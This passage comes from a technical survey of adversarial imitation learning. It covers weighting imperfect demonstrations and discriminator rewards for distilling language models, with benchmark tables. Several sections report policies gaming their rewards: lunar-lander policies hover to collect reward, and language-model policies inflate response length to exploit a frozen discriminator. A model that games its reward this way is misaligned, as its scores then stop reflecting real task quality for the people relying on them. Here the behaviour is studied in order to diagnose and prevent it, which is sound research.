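|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
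| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains over GAD are small, from 1.0 to 2.0 points, but the pool scores higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These comparisons are not independent, because the judges graded the same responses.

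There is less evidence about why the pool helps. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below 50% once, compared with six times under GAD. Both the policy and the discriminator differed between the two runs, so this doesn't show that the discriminator itself was steadier. In another test, the two final discriminators ranked the same responses, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool changed the reward, but the test can't show which ranking was better.

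### When to weight and when to accept the bias

Weights work best when the mismatch lies in a variable with few, countable values, such as the scene layout, the task or the noise level. The effective sample size is worth calculating before training. If it is too small, changing how the data is collected often helps more than clipping or flattening the weights. In the example with z, recording 100 new demonstrations with z in half of them would raise the effective sample size from 12 to 61.

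For samples from earlier policies, accepting some bias and keeping the buffer short is usually better. The unwanted term log(ρ_π/ρ_B) depends on how far the policy has moved since the buffer began to fill, so a shorter buffer or slower policy updates reduce it without any density estimate. Full importance weights are rarely practical for long episodes or long responses, because they multiply together a ratio for every step. They become practical when the runs are short and the policies' probabilities are known, or when the density of a whole trajectory has a simple formula, as in guided cost learning.

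Bias from the buffer does the most damage late in training, because log(ρ_E/ρ_π) shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches the expert, and even a small error can reverse the ranking of two samples. If progress stalls near the end, one can train one discriminator on the buffer and two on fresh samples with different random seeds. If the first ranks the policy's samples differently from the other two, while those two largely agree, the old samples are distorting the reward and the buffer should be shorter.

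## Weighting demonstrations of unequal or unknown quality

The importance weights in the previous section correct for samples from the wrong distribution while keeping the expert's behaviour as the target. But demonstrations often come from several people or controllers with different levels of skill, so it is unclear which behaviour the policy should imitate. Weights can help here too by changing which behaviour counts as the expert's, but an error in them then changes what the policy learns to do.

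Suppose good demonstrators supply a share α of the recorded state-action pairs and poor ones supply the rest:

ρ_E = α·ρ_good + (1 − α)·ρ_poor

The ideal logit is still log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so the reward leads the policy to match the mixture of demonstrators, including how often they make each mistake. Suppose the good demonstrators supply one third of the data and choose action A 90% of the time, while the poor ones choose it 30% of the time and otherwise choose B. The data then contains A and B equally often. A policy that already chooses A 90% of the time gets a logit of −0.59 for A and +1.61 for B, so the reward pulls it away from the good behaviour. More recordings of the same kind or a regularizer wouldn't help, because the discriminator already fits the data correctly.

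### Confidence scores for some of the demonstrations

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that someone can give a pair x a confidence score r(x), the probability that x came from the good policy. Bayes' rule then gives

ρ_good(x) = r(x)·ρ_E(x)/α,

so weighting each demonstrated pair by r/α makes the data count as if only the good policy had produced it. In the example, A has a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.067. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2, which turn the even split into 90% and 10%. The average score serves as the estimate of α.

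Scoring every pair is expensive, so their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), starts with scores for only some of them. In the first step, a classifier learns to predict the missing scores. If h is its prediction and β is the share of pairs without scores, the loss is the sum of two averages:

- over scored pairs: −r log h − (1 − r − β) log(1 − h)
- over unscored pairs: −β log(1 − h)

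Both sets come from the same distribution, so the two β terms cancel on average, and the classifier is trained toward the same scores as with ordinary cross-entropy. The unscored pairs only make the estimate less noisy. In the second step, GAIL runs as usual, except that the discriminator's loss for a demonstrated pair is −(r/α) log D.

The same paper's other method, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction step. It leaves the poor behaviour in the demonstrations and mixes the same behaviour into the policy's data. The discriminator compares ρ_E with α·ρ_π + (1 − α)·ρ_poor, and the two are equal only if ρ_π = ρ_good. Scored demonstrations, weighted by 1 − r, approximate ρ_poor. The drawback is that the policy's reward becomes nearly constant when α is small, because the policy supplies only a share α of the mixture.

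To avoid this, Wu and colleagues raised the policy's share to at least 0.7 in their experiments, which changes the target. With α = 1/3, the two sides now match when the policy is 48% good and 52% poor behaviour, which in the example means choosing A 59% of the time. IC-GAIL still came close to the good policy on four of five simulated robots, so its theory doesn't explain its results.

The demonstrations in these experiments came in equal numbers from a fully trained controller and two earlier versions of it. Only 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods clearly beat GAIL trained on all the data without weights. Training on only the scored pairs, with weights, also helped, but left too little data to reach the good policy. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL ended slightly higher. On the Ant task, adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to the scores did little harm.

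A classifier trained on the demonstrations, not a person, produced these scores, so they estimated the probability that the theory requires. In practice, Wu and colleagues suggest using the share of crowd workers who call a pair optimal, or asking one person to rate it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Either number may differ from the probability that the pair came from the good policy.

### Frequent but poor behaviour

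That difference leads to the main objection to 2IWIL, which *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two actions in one state. The first has a score of 0.2 and the second 0.8, but the first occurs five times as often. Its total weight is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the second, so the discriminator treats the worse action as more expert-like.

If the scores are true probabilities, however, this is correct, because the good policy then chooses the first action 56% of the time. The objection holds when the scores are quality ratings that don't depend on how often an action occurs. A common mistake rated 0.2 then keeps far too much weight. People asked to judge a demonstration will probably give ratings of this kind, so the objection matters in practice even though 2IWIL's derivation is sound.

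PN-GAIL uses each demonstrated pair as both positive and negative evidence. Its loss for a demonstrated pair is

−r log D − (1 − r) log(1 − D),

and for a policy pair it is −log(1 − D), as in GAIL. The ideal output is D = r·ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). However common a pair is in the demonstrations, D cannot exceed r, so GAIL's reward cannot exceed −log(1 − r). This limit is 0.22 for a score of 0.2 and 1.61 for a score of 0.8. In the example with two actions, the rewards are equal when the policy chooses the worse action 28% of the time, compared with 56% under 2IWIL.

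The correction has a drawback when the scores are exact probabilities. In the earlier example with A and B, PN-GAIL's reward is still higher for A than for B when the policy always chooses A, even though the good demonstrators choose B 10% of the time. This helps if B is a mistake, but not if the good demonstrators had a reason to vary their choices.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in 2IWIL's first step. With 20% of pairs scored, β is 0.8, so the factor 1 − r − β is negative for every score r above 0.2. The loss then falls without limit as the classifier's prediction for such a pair approaches 1. Wu and colleagues had seen the loss become negative and added a safeguard, but the predictions were still poor. A balanced version of the loss cut the average error from 0.21 to 0.06 on Ant and from 0.13 to 0.01 on Walker2d. This version also limits the correction based on unscored pairs to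 a very small range, so much of the gain may come from relying on the scored pairs alone.

PN-GAIL's tests covered six control tasks with five random seeds each. Five of the tasks reused the demonstrations and scores of Wu and colleagues, which range from 25 pairs on Swimmer to 2,500 on HalfCheetah. PN-GAIL had the highest return on all six tasks. On Walker2d, neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL did better than unweighted GAIL.

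The sixth task, balancing a pendulum, tests the objection directly. A mediocre controller supplied four times as many demonstrations as the good one, and the scores were normalized rewards, so they rated quality. The older methods failed on this task. PN-GAIL's average return of −466 is only about two thirds of the way from a random policy's (−1,201) to the good controller's (−117), though Liu and colleagues call the result near-optimal.

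On Ant, with ten poor demonstrations for every good one, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL scored close to GAIL. PN-GAIL scored 2,960, with a standard deviation of 851, compared with 4,272 for the good controller. A method that infers its weights from rankings of whole trajectories scored 2,337, with a standard deviation of 735. PN-GAIL therefore clearly outperforms the older score-based methods when most demonstrations are poor, but its lead over the ranking-based method is less certain.

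### Weights without labels

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, tried to do without scores altogether. Their method, WGAIL, starts from the advantage A(s,a), which here measures how much better an action is than the demonstrators' average in that state. They show that weights of e^(A/κ), where κ is a positive constant, turn the demonstrators' policy into a better one. The advantage is unknown, so they replace it with the logarithm of the demonstrators' action probability. For an ideal discriminator, this leads to

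w(s,a) = [D/(1 − D) · π(a|s)]^(1/(κ+1)),

where π is the policy in training. Both factors are available during training. The weights multiply the demonstrations' loss, the discriminator and policy train again, and the cycle repeats.

WGAIL's replacement for the advantage rests on the strong assumption that the most common action is the best. In the example where the data contains A and B equally often, the ideal weights are equal, so weighting changes nothing. If the demonstrators make a mistake 60% of the time, the weights with κ = 1 raise the mistake's share of the target from 60% to 69%. WGAIL can therefore amplify a mistake that is more common than the right action.

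Its experimental results are consistent with this. The table shows how far simulated robots travelled when half the demonstrations came from the best controller and half from an early version of it.

| Task | GAIL | 2IWIL | WGAIL | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 113.6 | 130.1 | 182.0 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 85.3 | 85.9 | 190.2 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

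The comparison puts 2IWIL at a disadvantage because all pairs from one controller had the same rough score. WGAIL's gain over GAIL is still large on three of the tasks. On Ant, the gain disappeared and both methods failed when the best controller supplied 12.5% of the data or less. WGAIL did worse than GAIL on Walker2d in later tests by Liu and colleagues, who attribute this to the low share of good demonstrations.

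The weights also depend on the discriminator, which is trained using those weights. Wang and colleagues note that the formula requires an ideal discriminator. They argue that early in training the discriminator can stand in for the ideal one because it easily distinguishes the policy's behavior from the demonstrations, so they estimate the weights only then. But the discriminator's density-ratio estimates are also likely to be worst early in training.

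If a saturated discriminator gives every demonstration the same logit, such as +8, the weights depend only on π(a|s). Demonstrations that the policy already imitates then gain influence regardless of their quality.

Exaggerated logits can instead keep the weights from settling. Suppose the discriminator outputs c times the correct logit for every input while the policy stays fixed. Each cycle then multiplies any existing difference between the log weights of two demonstrations by c/(κ + 1). With an ideal discriminator, c is 1 and the weights settle. If c exceeds κ + 1, the differences grow without limit and a few demonstrations end up with nearly all the weight. Stopping the estimation early limits this growth but doesn't correct the weights.

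In the published experiments, the weights ranked the sources correctly. On Ant, with equal numbers of demonstrations from three controllers, the weights averaged 0.007 for the worst controller, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. Circularity is therefore a risk, but it does not always cause failure. One way to check for it is to split the demonstrations in half, train a discriminator on each half, and use each one to weight the half it has not seen. If these weights differ greatly from the original ones, the discriminator has memorized its data.

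*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang et al., 2021) describes a related method that is even more directly circular, because it keeps or drops each demonstration according to the reward GAIL itself assigns to it.

### Knowing who recorded each demonstration

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstrators' identities as information about quality. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same poor behaviour, but in different proportions, so behaviour that is more common among the more skilled demonstrators is likely to be good.

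Suppose 80% of one demonstrator's behaviour is good and 20% of another's. With the action probabilities from the first example, they choose A 78% and 42% of the time. The poor behaviour cancels in

ρ_good = (0.8·ρ_1 − 0.2·ρ_2)/0.6,

which gives 90% for A, the good policy's true value. The method, LEOS-IL, doesn't know the proportions in advance. It trains a classifier to predict who recorded each pair, derives a score for each pair from that, and alternates between updating the scores and the proportions. The scores then serve as a reward through GAIL's formula, and training keeps refining them with the policy's own samples.

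Demonstrators' identities alone aren't enough to tell which of the two behaviours is good, because swapping the labels "good" and "poor" explains the data equally well. LEOS-IL therefore asks an expert to judge a few samples, and one can be enough. Pan and colleagues report that LEOS-IL did about as well as methods trained only on the good demonstrations, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was good. WGAIL breaks down in that range. The main weakness of LEOS-IL is its assumption that demonstrators share the same poor behaviour, since real drivers or robot operators may each make their own kind of mistake.

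All these methods look for one good policy within the data, which can be too strict. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting by similarity to an expert wastes demonstrations that are good but unlike the expert's, so it gives a high weight to any action better than the current policy's. Even an excellent demonstration is of little use if the robot's body can't perform it. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) reduces the influence of such demonstrations without needing confidence labels.

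### Scaling the reward by the expert's support

Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) puts the weight on the reward instead of the demonstrations. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, estimate whether a state-action pair lies in the expert's support, meaning the set of pairs that the expert might produce. A network f̂ learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network f, using expert pairs only. It copies them well on familiar pairs and usually badly elsewhere, so

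support score = e^(−σ·‖f̂(s,a) − f(s,a)‖²)

is close to 1 for expert-like pairs and close to 0 for most others. The constant σ sets how fast the score falls. In the version that worked best, the reward is this score multiplied by D.

The support score never changes during training, so it can steady the reward when the discriminator is unreliable. But SAIL assumes that all demonstrations are good. Mistakes in the recordings are also part of the support, and even rare ones can score close to 1. SAIL also can't restore a flat reward by itself, because a D near zero makes the product nearly zero. If GRPO then standardizes the rewards, the ranking mostly follows the support score.

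On a simulated humanoid, SAIL averaged 10,590 with a standard deviation of 52 over 50 episodes, while GAIL with D as its reward averaged 10,133 with a standard deviation of 1,859. The difference came mainly from occasional falls. On Ant, GAIL scored 1,013 with its usual reward formula. Using D as the reward raised this to 3,413, and adding the support score raised it to 4,176, so most of the improvement came from using D, which is bounded. All these figures come from the best of five training runs, so they show little about how reliably SAIL trains.

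Wang and colleagues also ran tests on a simulated lunar lander, using ten human demonstrations and episodes that did not end early. SAIL scored 257, about the same as the human, while two versions of GAIL scored 170 and −69. GAIL's policies sometimes hovered over the landing site to collect more reward. SAIL's reward is never negative either, and its policies also alternated between hovering and landing during training.

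### Treating policy samples as unlabelled

The policy's samples also vary in quality. As the policy improves, some of its attempts succeed, but GAIL's discriminator is still trained to label all of them 0. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this forces the discriminator to use irrelevant differences to distinguish successful attempts from demonstrations. They instead treat the demonstrations as successes and the policy's samples as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

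Let η be the share of policy samples that are successes, and assume that these have the same distribution as the expert's:

ρ_π = η·ρ_E + (1 − η)·ρ_fail

A classifier for success and failure should minimize

η·E_expert[−log D] + (1 − η)·E_fail[−log(1 − D)],

where E is an average over the samples named. Nobody has labelled the failures, but the mixture equation allows a substitution, since (1 − η)·E_fail = E_policy − η·E_expert. The loss becomes

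η·E_expert[−log D] + E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

For a single kind of sample, the ideal output is D = η·ρ_E/ρ_π, capped at 1. In the following example, the true share is 0.5, and the failures are 10% lifts that end in a drop, 30% approaches and 60% misses.

| Sample | Expert | Policy | GAIL's D | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 (correct) | η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object lifted | 80% | 45% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1 |
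| Arm approaches | 20% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Arm misses | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If η is too low, even a lifted object looks more like a failure than a success. If η is too high, merely approaching the object counts as a success, and the reward for lifting it has no upper limit. Xu and Denil saw this pattern on a simulated lifting task, where the discriminator rejected everything at low values of η and accepted everything at high values. A value of 0.5 worked best.

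The samples are in the same order in every column, including GAIL's, so the new loss would change little except the spacing for an ideal discriminator. Its benefit must come from how real networks train. The last two terms of the loss together estimate the average loss on failures, which can't be negative. But a network that memorizes the demonstrations can make this estimate negative by pushing D towards 1 on every demonstration and towards 0 on every policy sample. The practical version of the method reverses the update for these two terms when their sum falls below a small negative limit.

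Because −log(1 − D) is also GAIL's reward, this safeguard keeps the policy's average reward from falling much below η times the demonstrations' average. With η = 0.5, the discriminator can no longer give all the policy's samples a reward near zero while giving the demonstrations a high one. The samples it then classifies as successes depend on the network, so they may still be the wrong ones.

In the experiments, the discriminator received camera images and the policy received numerical states. Ordinary GAIL was enough for a simple walking task. With 50 demonstrations of lifting an object, the policy trained with the new loss performed close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL with data augmentation. With 200 demonstrations of stacking blocks, it performed much better than GAIL but remained below the expert. Throughout training on the lifting task, the discriminator trained with the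 new loss also classified expert recordings outside its training data as expert, while GAIL's discriminator increasingly misclassified them.

A fixed η is wrong for most of training, because the true share starts near zero and should rise towards one. When the policy matches the expert, the ideal output is η for every sample. A discriminator trained with η = 0.5 will therefore accept about half of the policy's samples, however good they are, and its output can't be used to estimate the success rate.

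### Choosing by the labels available

| What is known about the demonstrations | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable quality labels for all of them | Drop the poor ones and use ordinary GAIL | Too few remain |
| Probabilities of being good, for some pairs | 2IWIL with the balanced classifier | The scores are really quality ratings |
| Quality ratings for some pairs | PN-GAIL | It removes useful variety |
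| Who recorded each one, plus a few expert judgements | LEOS-IL | Each demonstrator makes different mistakes |
| Only that most are good | GAIL, then WGAIL for comparison | The weights strengthen a common mistake |
| That all are good, but the discriminator memorizes them | Positive-unlabelled loss, or SAIL | A wrong η, or a misleading support score |

If most demonstrations are poor and have no labels or demonstrator identities, none of these methods can distinguish a rare skill from a rare mistake. Scoring a small random sample is then more useful than spending the time tuning the weights. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Ant, PN-GAIL performed only slightly worse with 1% of the pairs scored (about six of 600) than with 20%.

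## Using discriminator rewards to train language models

When the expert is a strong language model, most demonstrations are good, so weighting them by quality matters less. The harder problem is that a discriminator can usually recognize the expert's text by its style, which reveals little about whether a response is correct.

A discriminator can identify the source of a response by its style because small differences add up across tokens. If each token adds an average of 0.02 to the log density ratio in the expert's favour, a 300-token response has a log density ratio of 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. Frequent use of bullet points or certain phrases can therefore be enough to identify the source. A reward based on such habits is useful for teaching the policy to copy the expert's style, but not for teaching it mathematics.

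### Choosing the samples to compare

The expert's and the policy's responses should answer the same prompts and have the same form. In a bug-fixing task in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrations contained only finished programs, while the policy reasoned before writing code. They removed the reasoning from the policy's responses before giving them to the discriminator, since the presence of reasoning alone would have been enough to distinguish the two sources.

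In story writing, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on length, which made the length of the policy's stories swing widely during training. Training was steadier, and the policy did better, when another language model first summarized each story's plot, style and tone and the discriminator read only that short summary.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the labels instead of the text. Its method, R-AIRL, labels the expert's solutions positive, as usual, but also labels positive any policy solution whose final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions that have been corrupted, for example by changing a number or turning a plus sign into a minus. Both classes then contain both styles, so the discriminator can no longer separate them by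 style.

The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy is measured with one answer per problem. The reranking gain is the improvement from sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. AUC is the probability that a correct solution scores above an incorrect one, so 50% is chance.

| Samples for the discriminator | Accuracy | Reranking gain | AUC |
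|---|---|---|---|
| Expert positive, policy negative | 31% | 4 points | 62% |
| Agreeing policy answers also positive | 56% | 8 points | 77% |
| With changed numbers in expert solutions | 58% | 10 points | 78% |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | 15 points | 84% |
| With changed symbols | 56% | 18 points | 85% |

The agreeing answers produced nearly all of the policy's improvement, while the corrupted solutions mainly helped the discriminator rank samples. Compared with the usual labels, the full set of corruptions raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

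The new labels also change what the discriminator estimates. A solution that only the policy would write can now have a D close to 1 if its answer agrees with the expert's, so the output is closer to an estimate of correctness than to a density ratio.

R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with fine-tuning. But a reward from an external verifier, which checks the final answer, did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations, and brought the same model to 89.0% on GSM8K. R-AIRL already has to compare final answers to label its samples, so rewarding matching answers directly would be simpler and may work just as well.

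Unlike a check of final answers, the discriminator can score each part of a solution. When the researchers planted an error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward was within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. These scores were less reliable for training. Scoring only the end of each solution worked best in seven of the nine combinations, and scoring every token left the 7-billion-parameter model at 38.4% on GSM8K.

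### Warming up the policy and the discriminator

GAD, the distillation method of Chi and colleagues, makes three passes over the data. In the first, the policy learns to reproduce the expert's responses through supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent of behaviour cloning for text, while the discriminator learns to score those responses above the policy's. The other two passes are adversarial training.

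Warming up the policy brings its responses closer to the expert's, so the discriminator can't separate them as easily. Warming up the discriminator keeps the policy from starting out by following nearly random scores. Chi and colleagues left out each part in turn with a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o graded the results, with 50 again meaning equal to a reference answer.

| Training | Main test set | Average of three other sets |
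|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the policy's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

GAD did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone when its discriminator was not warmed up. Warming up the discriminator takes little compute and seems worthwhile in general. R-AIRL also warms up its discriminator, for 250 steps.

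The evidence for warming up the policy by fine-tuning it before training with discriminator rewards is mixed. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested their method, PARED, with and without this warm-up. PARED's discriminator receives only eight features of each response. On one dataset, the trained policy beat the original model in 85.8% of comparisons with the warm-up and 72.1% without it. On another dataset, it won 66.6% with the warm-up and 71.7% without it.

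Fine-tuning can also teach a policy to stop reasoning if the demonstrations contain only final answers. Damani and colleagues therefore skipped fine-tuning for bug fixing.

### Training the discriminator

GAD's discriminator is a copy of the policy with an added layer that turns the last token's internal representation into a score. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Chi and colleagues tried larger discriminators, but a 7B discriminator lowered the 3B policy's main score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14B discriminator lowered the 7B policy's from 50.8 to 50.5. These differences are small, and a larger discriminator may need different settings, but one the same size as the policy is a sensible starting point.

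#### A critic that reasons about pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train one language model as both the policy and the discriminator, which it calls a critic. The critic reads a question with the expert's answer and the policy's, writes out its reasoning, and then either picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.

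In mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. The critic therefore gets a higher expected reward from declaring a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

These values suit tasks where the expert supplies only a final answer. If the policy gives the same answer, the two are indistinguishable, so the critic should declare a tie, which earns the policy 0.6. If the critic never declares a tie on a wrong answer, that answer earns more than 0.6 on average only if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time. The critic also doesn't see the policy's reasoning, and short final answers have little style that could reveal who wrote them.

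Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. In poetry writing, GPT-5 compared the policy's poem with a published one on the same theme. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the share of comparisons the policy won for poetry. "Best alternative" is the best of the other methods that work without a verifier.

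| Task | Policy size | Fine-tuning | Best alternative | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

These results show that discriminator rewards can improve more than a model's style. After training, the critic can also select among several answers. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

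Most parts of the design contribute to accuracy. With the smallest policy on DeepMath, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic answered without reasoning, because it then labeled every pair a tie. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged each answer separately, and 38.6% when the tie option was removed.

Accuracy fell furthest, to 35.4%, when the critic trained only on the latest answers. The policy then returned to old tricks once the critic could no longer detect them. RARO therefore draws half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all past answers. The persistent-negatives method similarly reuses recent answers.

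Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of training with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps on Countdown. On poetry, the rewards for both roles oscillated during training, so RARO's stability in mathematics may not carry over to open-ended writing.

#### A discriminator with eight named features

PARED, by contrast, uses a very simple discriminator. It is a logistic regression on eight features, their squares and the products of each pair, so its coefficients show how each feature affects the logit. The features are a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five topics, and the response's length. A separate language model, Gemma-3-27B, supplies the two scores.

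This restriction also limits what the policy can learn. Wiliński and colleagues show that, once the averages of all these terms match the expert's, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every response. The policy then gets no reward for improving anything else, such as factual accuracy that the helpfulness score doesn't capture.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote demonstrations for adult and child users, and each audience had its own discriminator. On prompts held out from training, the discriminators distinguished the demonstrations from responses by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. For each prompt, an AI judge then compared the highest-reward response out of 16 from GPT-OSS-20B with a random one. The highest-reward response won only 54.1% of the decided comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. For adults, the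 95% confidence interval ran from 48.8% to 59.3%, so the reward may have been no better than chance.

Wiliński and colleagues found that the candidates were quite similar, which may explain part of the gap. The result also fits the earlier distinction between telling the sources apart and ranking samples from one of them.

### Updating the policy

GAD and PARED both update the policy with GRPO. Chi and colleagues trained five models on GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts. The table shows grades on the main test set and average response length in tokens. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

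| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | Length after fine-tuning | Length after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning with every model on all four test sets, and the largest model scored slightly higher than its teacher. People preferred GAD's responses in more than half of the comparisons and the alternative in fewer than 30%, with few exceptions.

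All five models wrote longer responses than GPT-5-Chat, however, and AI judges often favour length, so some of the gain may come from length instead of quality. Chi and colleagues suggest that GAD keeps the original model's typical length, but on this test set the models' responses averaged only 322 to 345 tokens before training and grew longer with it. GRGC, which changes the spread of scores within each group, avoided this increase with the smallest model.

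PARED's training results are stronger than its reranking results. With 4,000 demonstrations, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model won 79.0% of comparisons with the original model. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward, reached 82.0%.

Training the fine-tuned model on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered its win rate to 73.8%. The demonstrations therefore added useful information about how to combine the features. But this didn't hold for a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where the plain average reached 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED. All these figures come from a single AI judge, and the confidence intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

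### Freezing the discriminator or refitting it

Freezing the discriminator takes less compute and keeps the reward function fixed, but the policy can learn to exploit the discriminator's errors. Chi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a policy, training a discriminator on the policy's outputs for two passes over the data, and then freezing the discriminator. After about 300 steps of policy training, responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator, ran for thousands of steps without a similar failure.

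PARED's discriminator has visible coefficients, which make it possible to see how this exploitation works. In the frozen discriminator, the coefficient of length (in units of 2,048 tokens) was +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and the coefficient of squared length was +2.75 and +0.88. The fine-tuned policy's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average. Ignoring interactions with other features, this growth adds about 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.0 to the child logit, without any improvement in content.

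The AUC between the expert's and the policy's responses fell to 0.076, so the discriminator scored the policy's response above the expert's about 92% of the time. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator, the average response length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54.

They then repeated the comparison without length among the features. The table shows win rates against the original model.

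| Features | Starting policy | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, with length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Freezing the discriminator did little harm once the policy could no longer exploit length. Refitting it didn't fully make up for a badly chosen feature. When training started from the original model, including length as a feature lowered performance by 12.5 points even with refitting.

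#### When a fixed reward has the right target

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, argue for training the discriminator only once. They work with flow-matching models, which generate images by gradually transforming noise. They train a discriminator to distinguish real images from images generated by the starting model, then use its logit as a fixed reward. Training also penalizes the model for deviating from the starting model.

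In the notation for language models, training maximizes the average of r(x,y) minus β · KL(π‖π_0), where π_0 is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then proportional to

π_0(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

For an ideal discriminator trained against the starting policy, the reward r is log(p_E/π_0). With β = 1, the starting policy cancels and the optimal policy is exactly the expert's distribution, p_E. The reward doesn't need updating because the penalty keeps the policy from moving past p_E.

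Refitting the discriminator changes the penalty's effect, because r is then log(p_E/π) for the current policy π. The reward alone would train the policy to match the expert, and the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point. Training settles where π is proportional to p_E^(1/(1+β)) · π_0^(β/(1+β)). The next table applies both results to the example in which the expert chooses A 80% of the time, with a starting policy that chooses it 50% of the time.

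| Penalty weight β | Final share of A, fixed reward | Final share of A, refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 80% |

A fixed log-ratio reward therefore needs a penalty weight of 1, while a refitted one needs a weight close to zero. GAD's weight is 0.001. A penalty this weak would let even an ideal frozen discriminator push the policy far past the expert, so the collapse that Chi and colleagues observed doesn't show that a fixed reward would fail with a stronger penalty.

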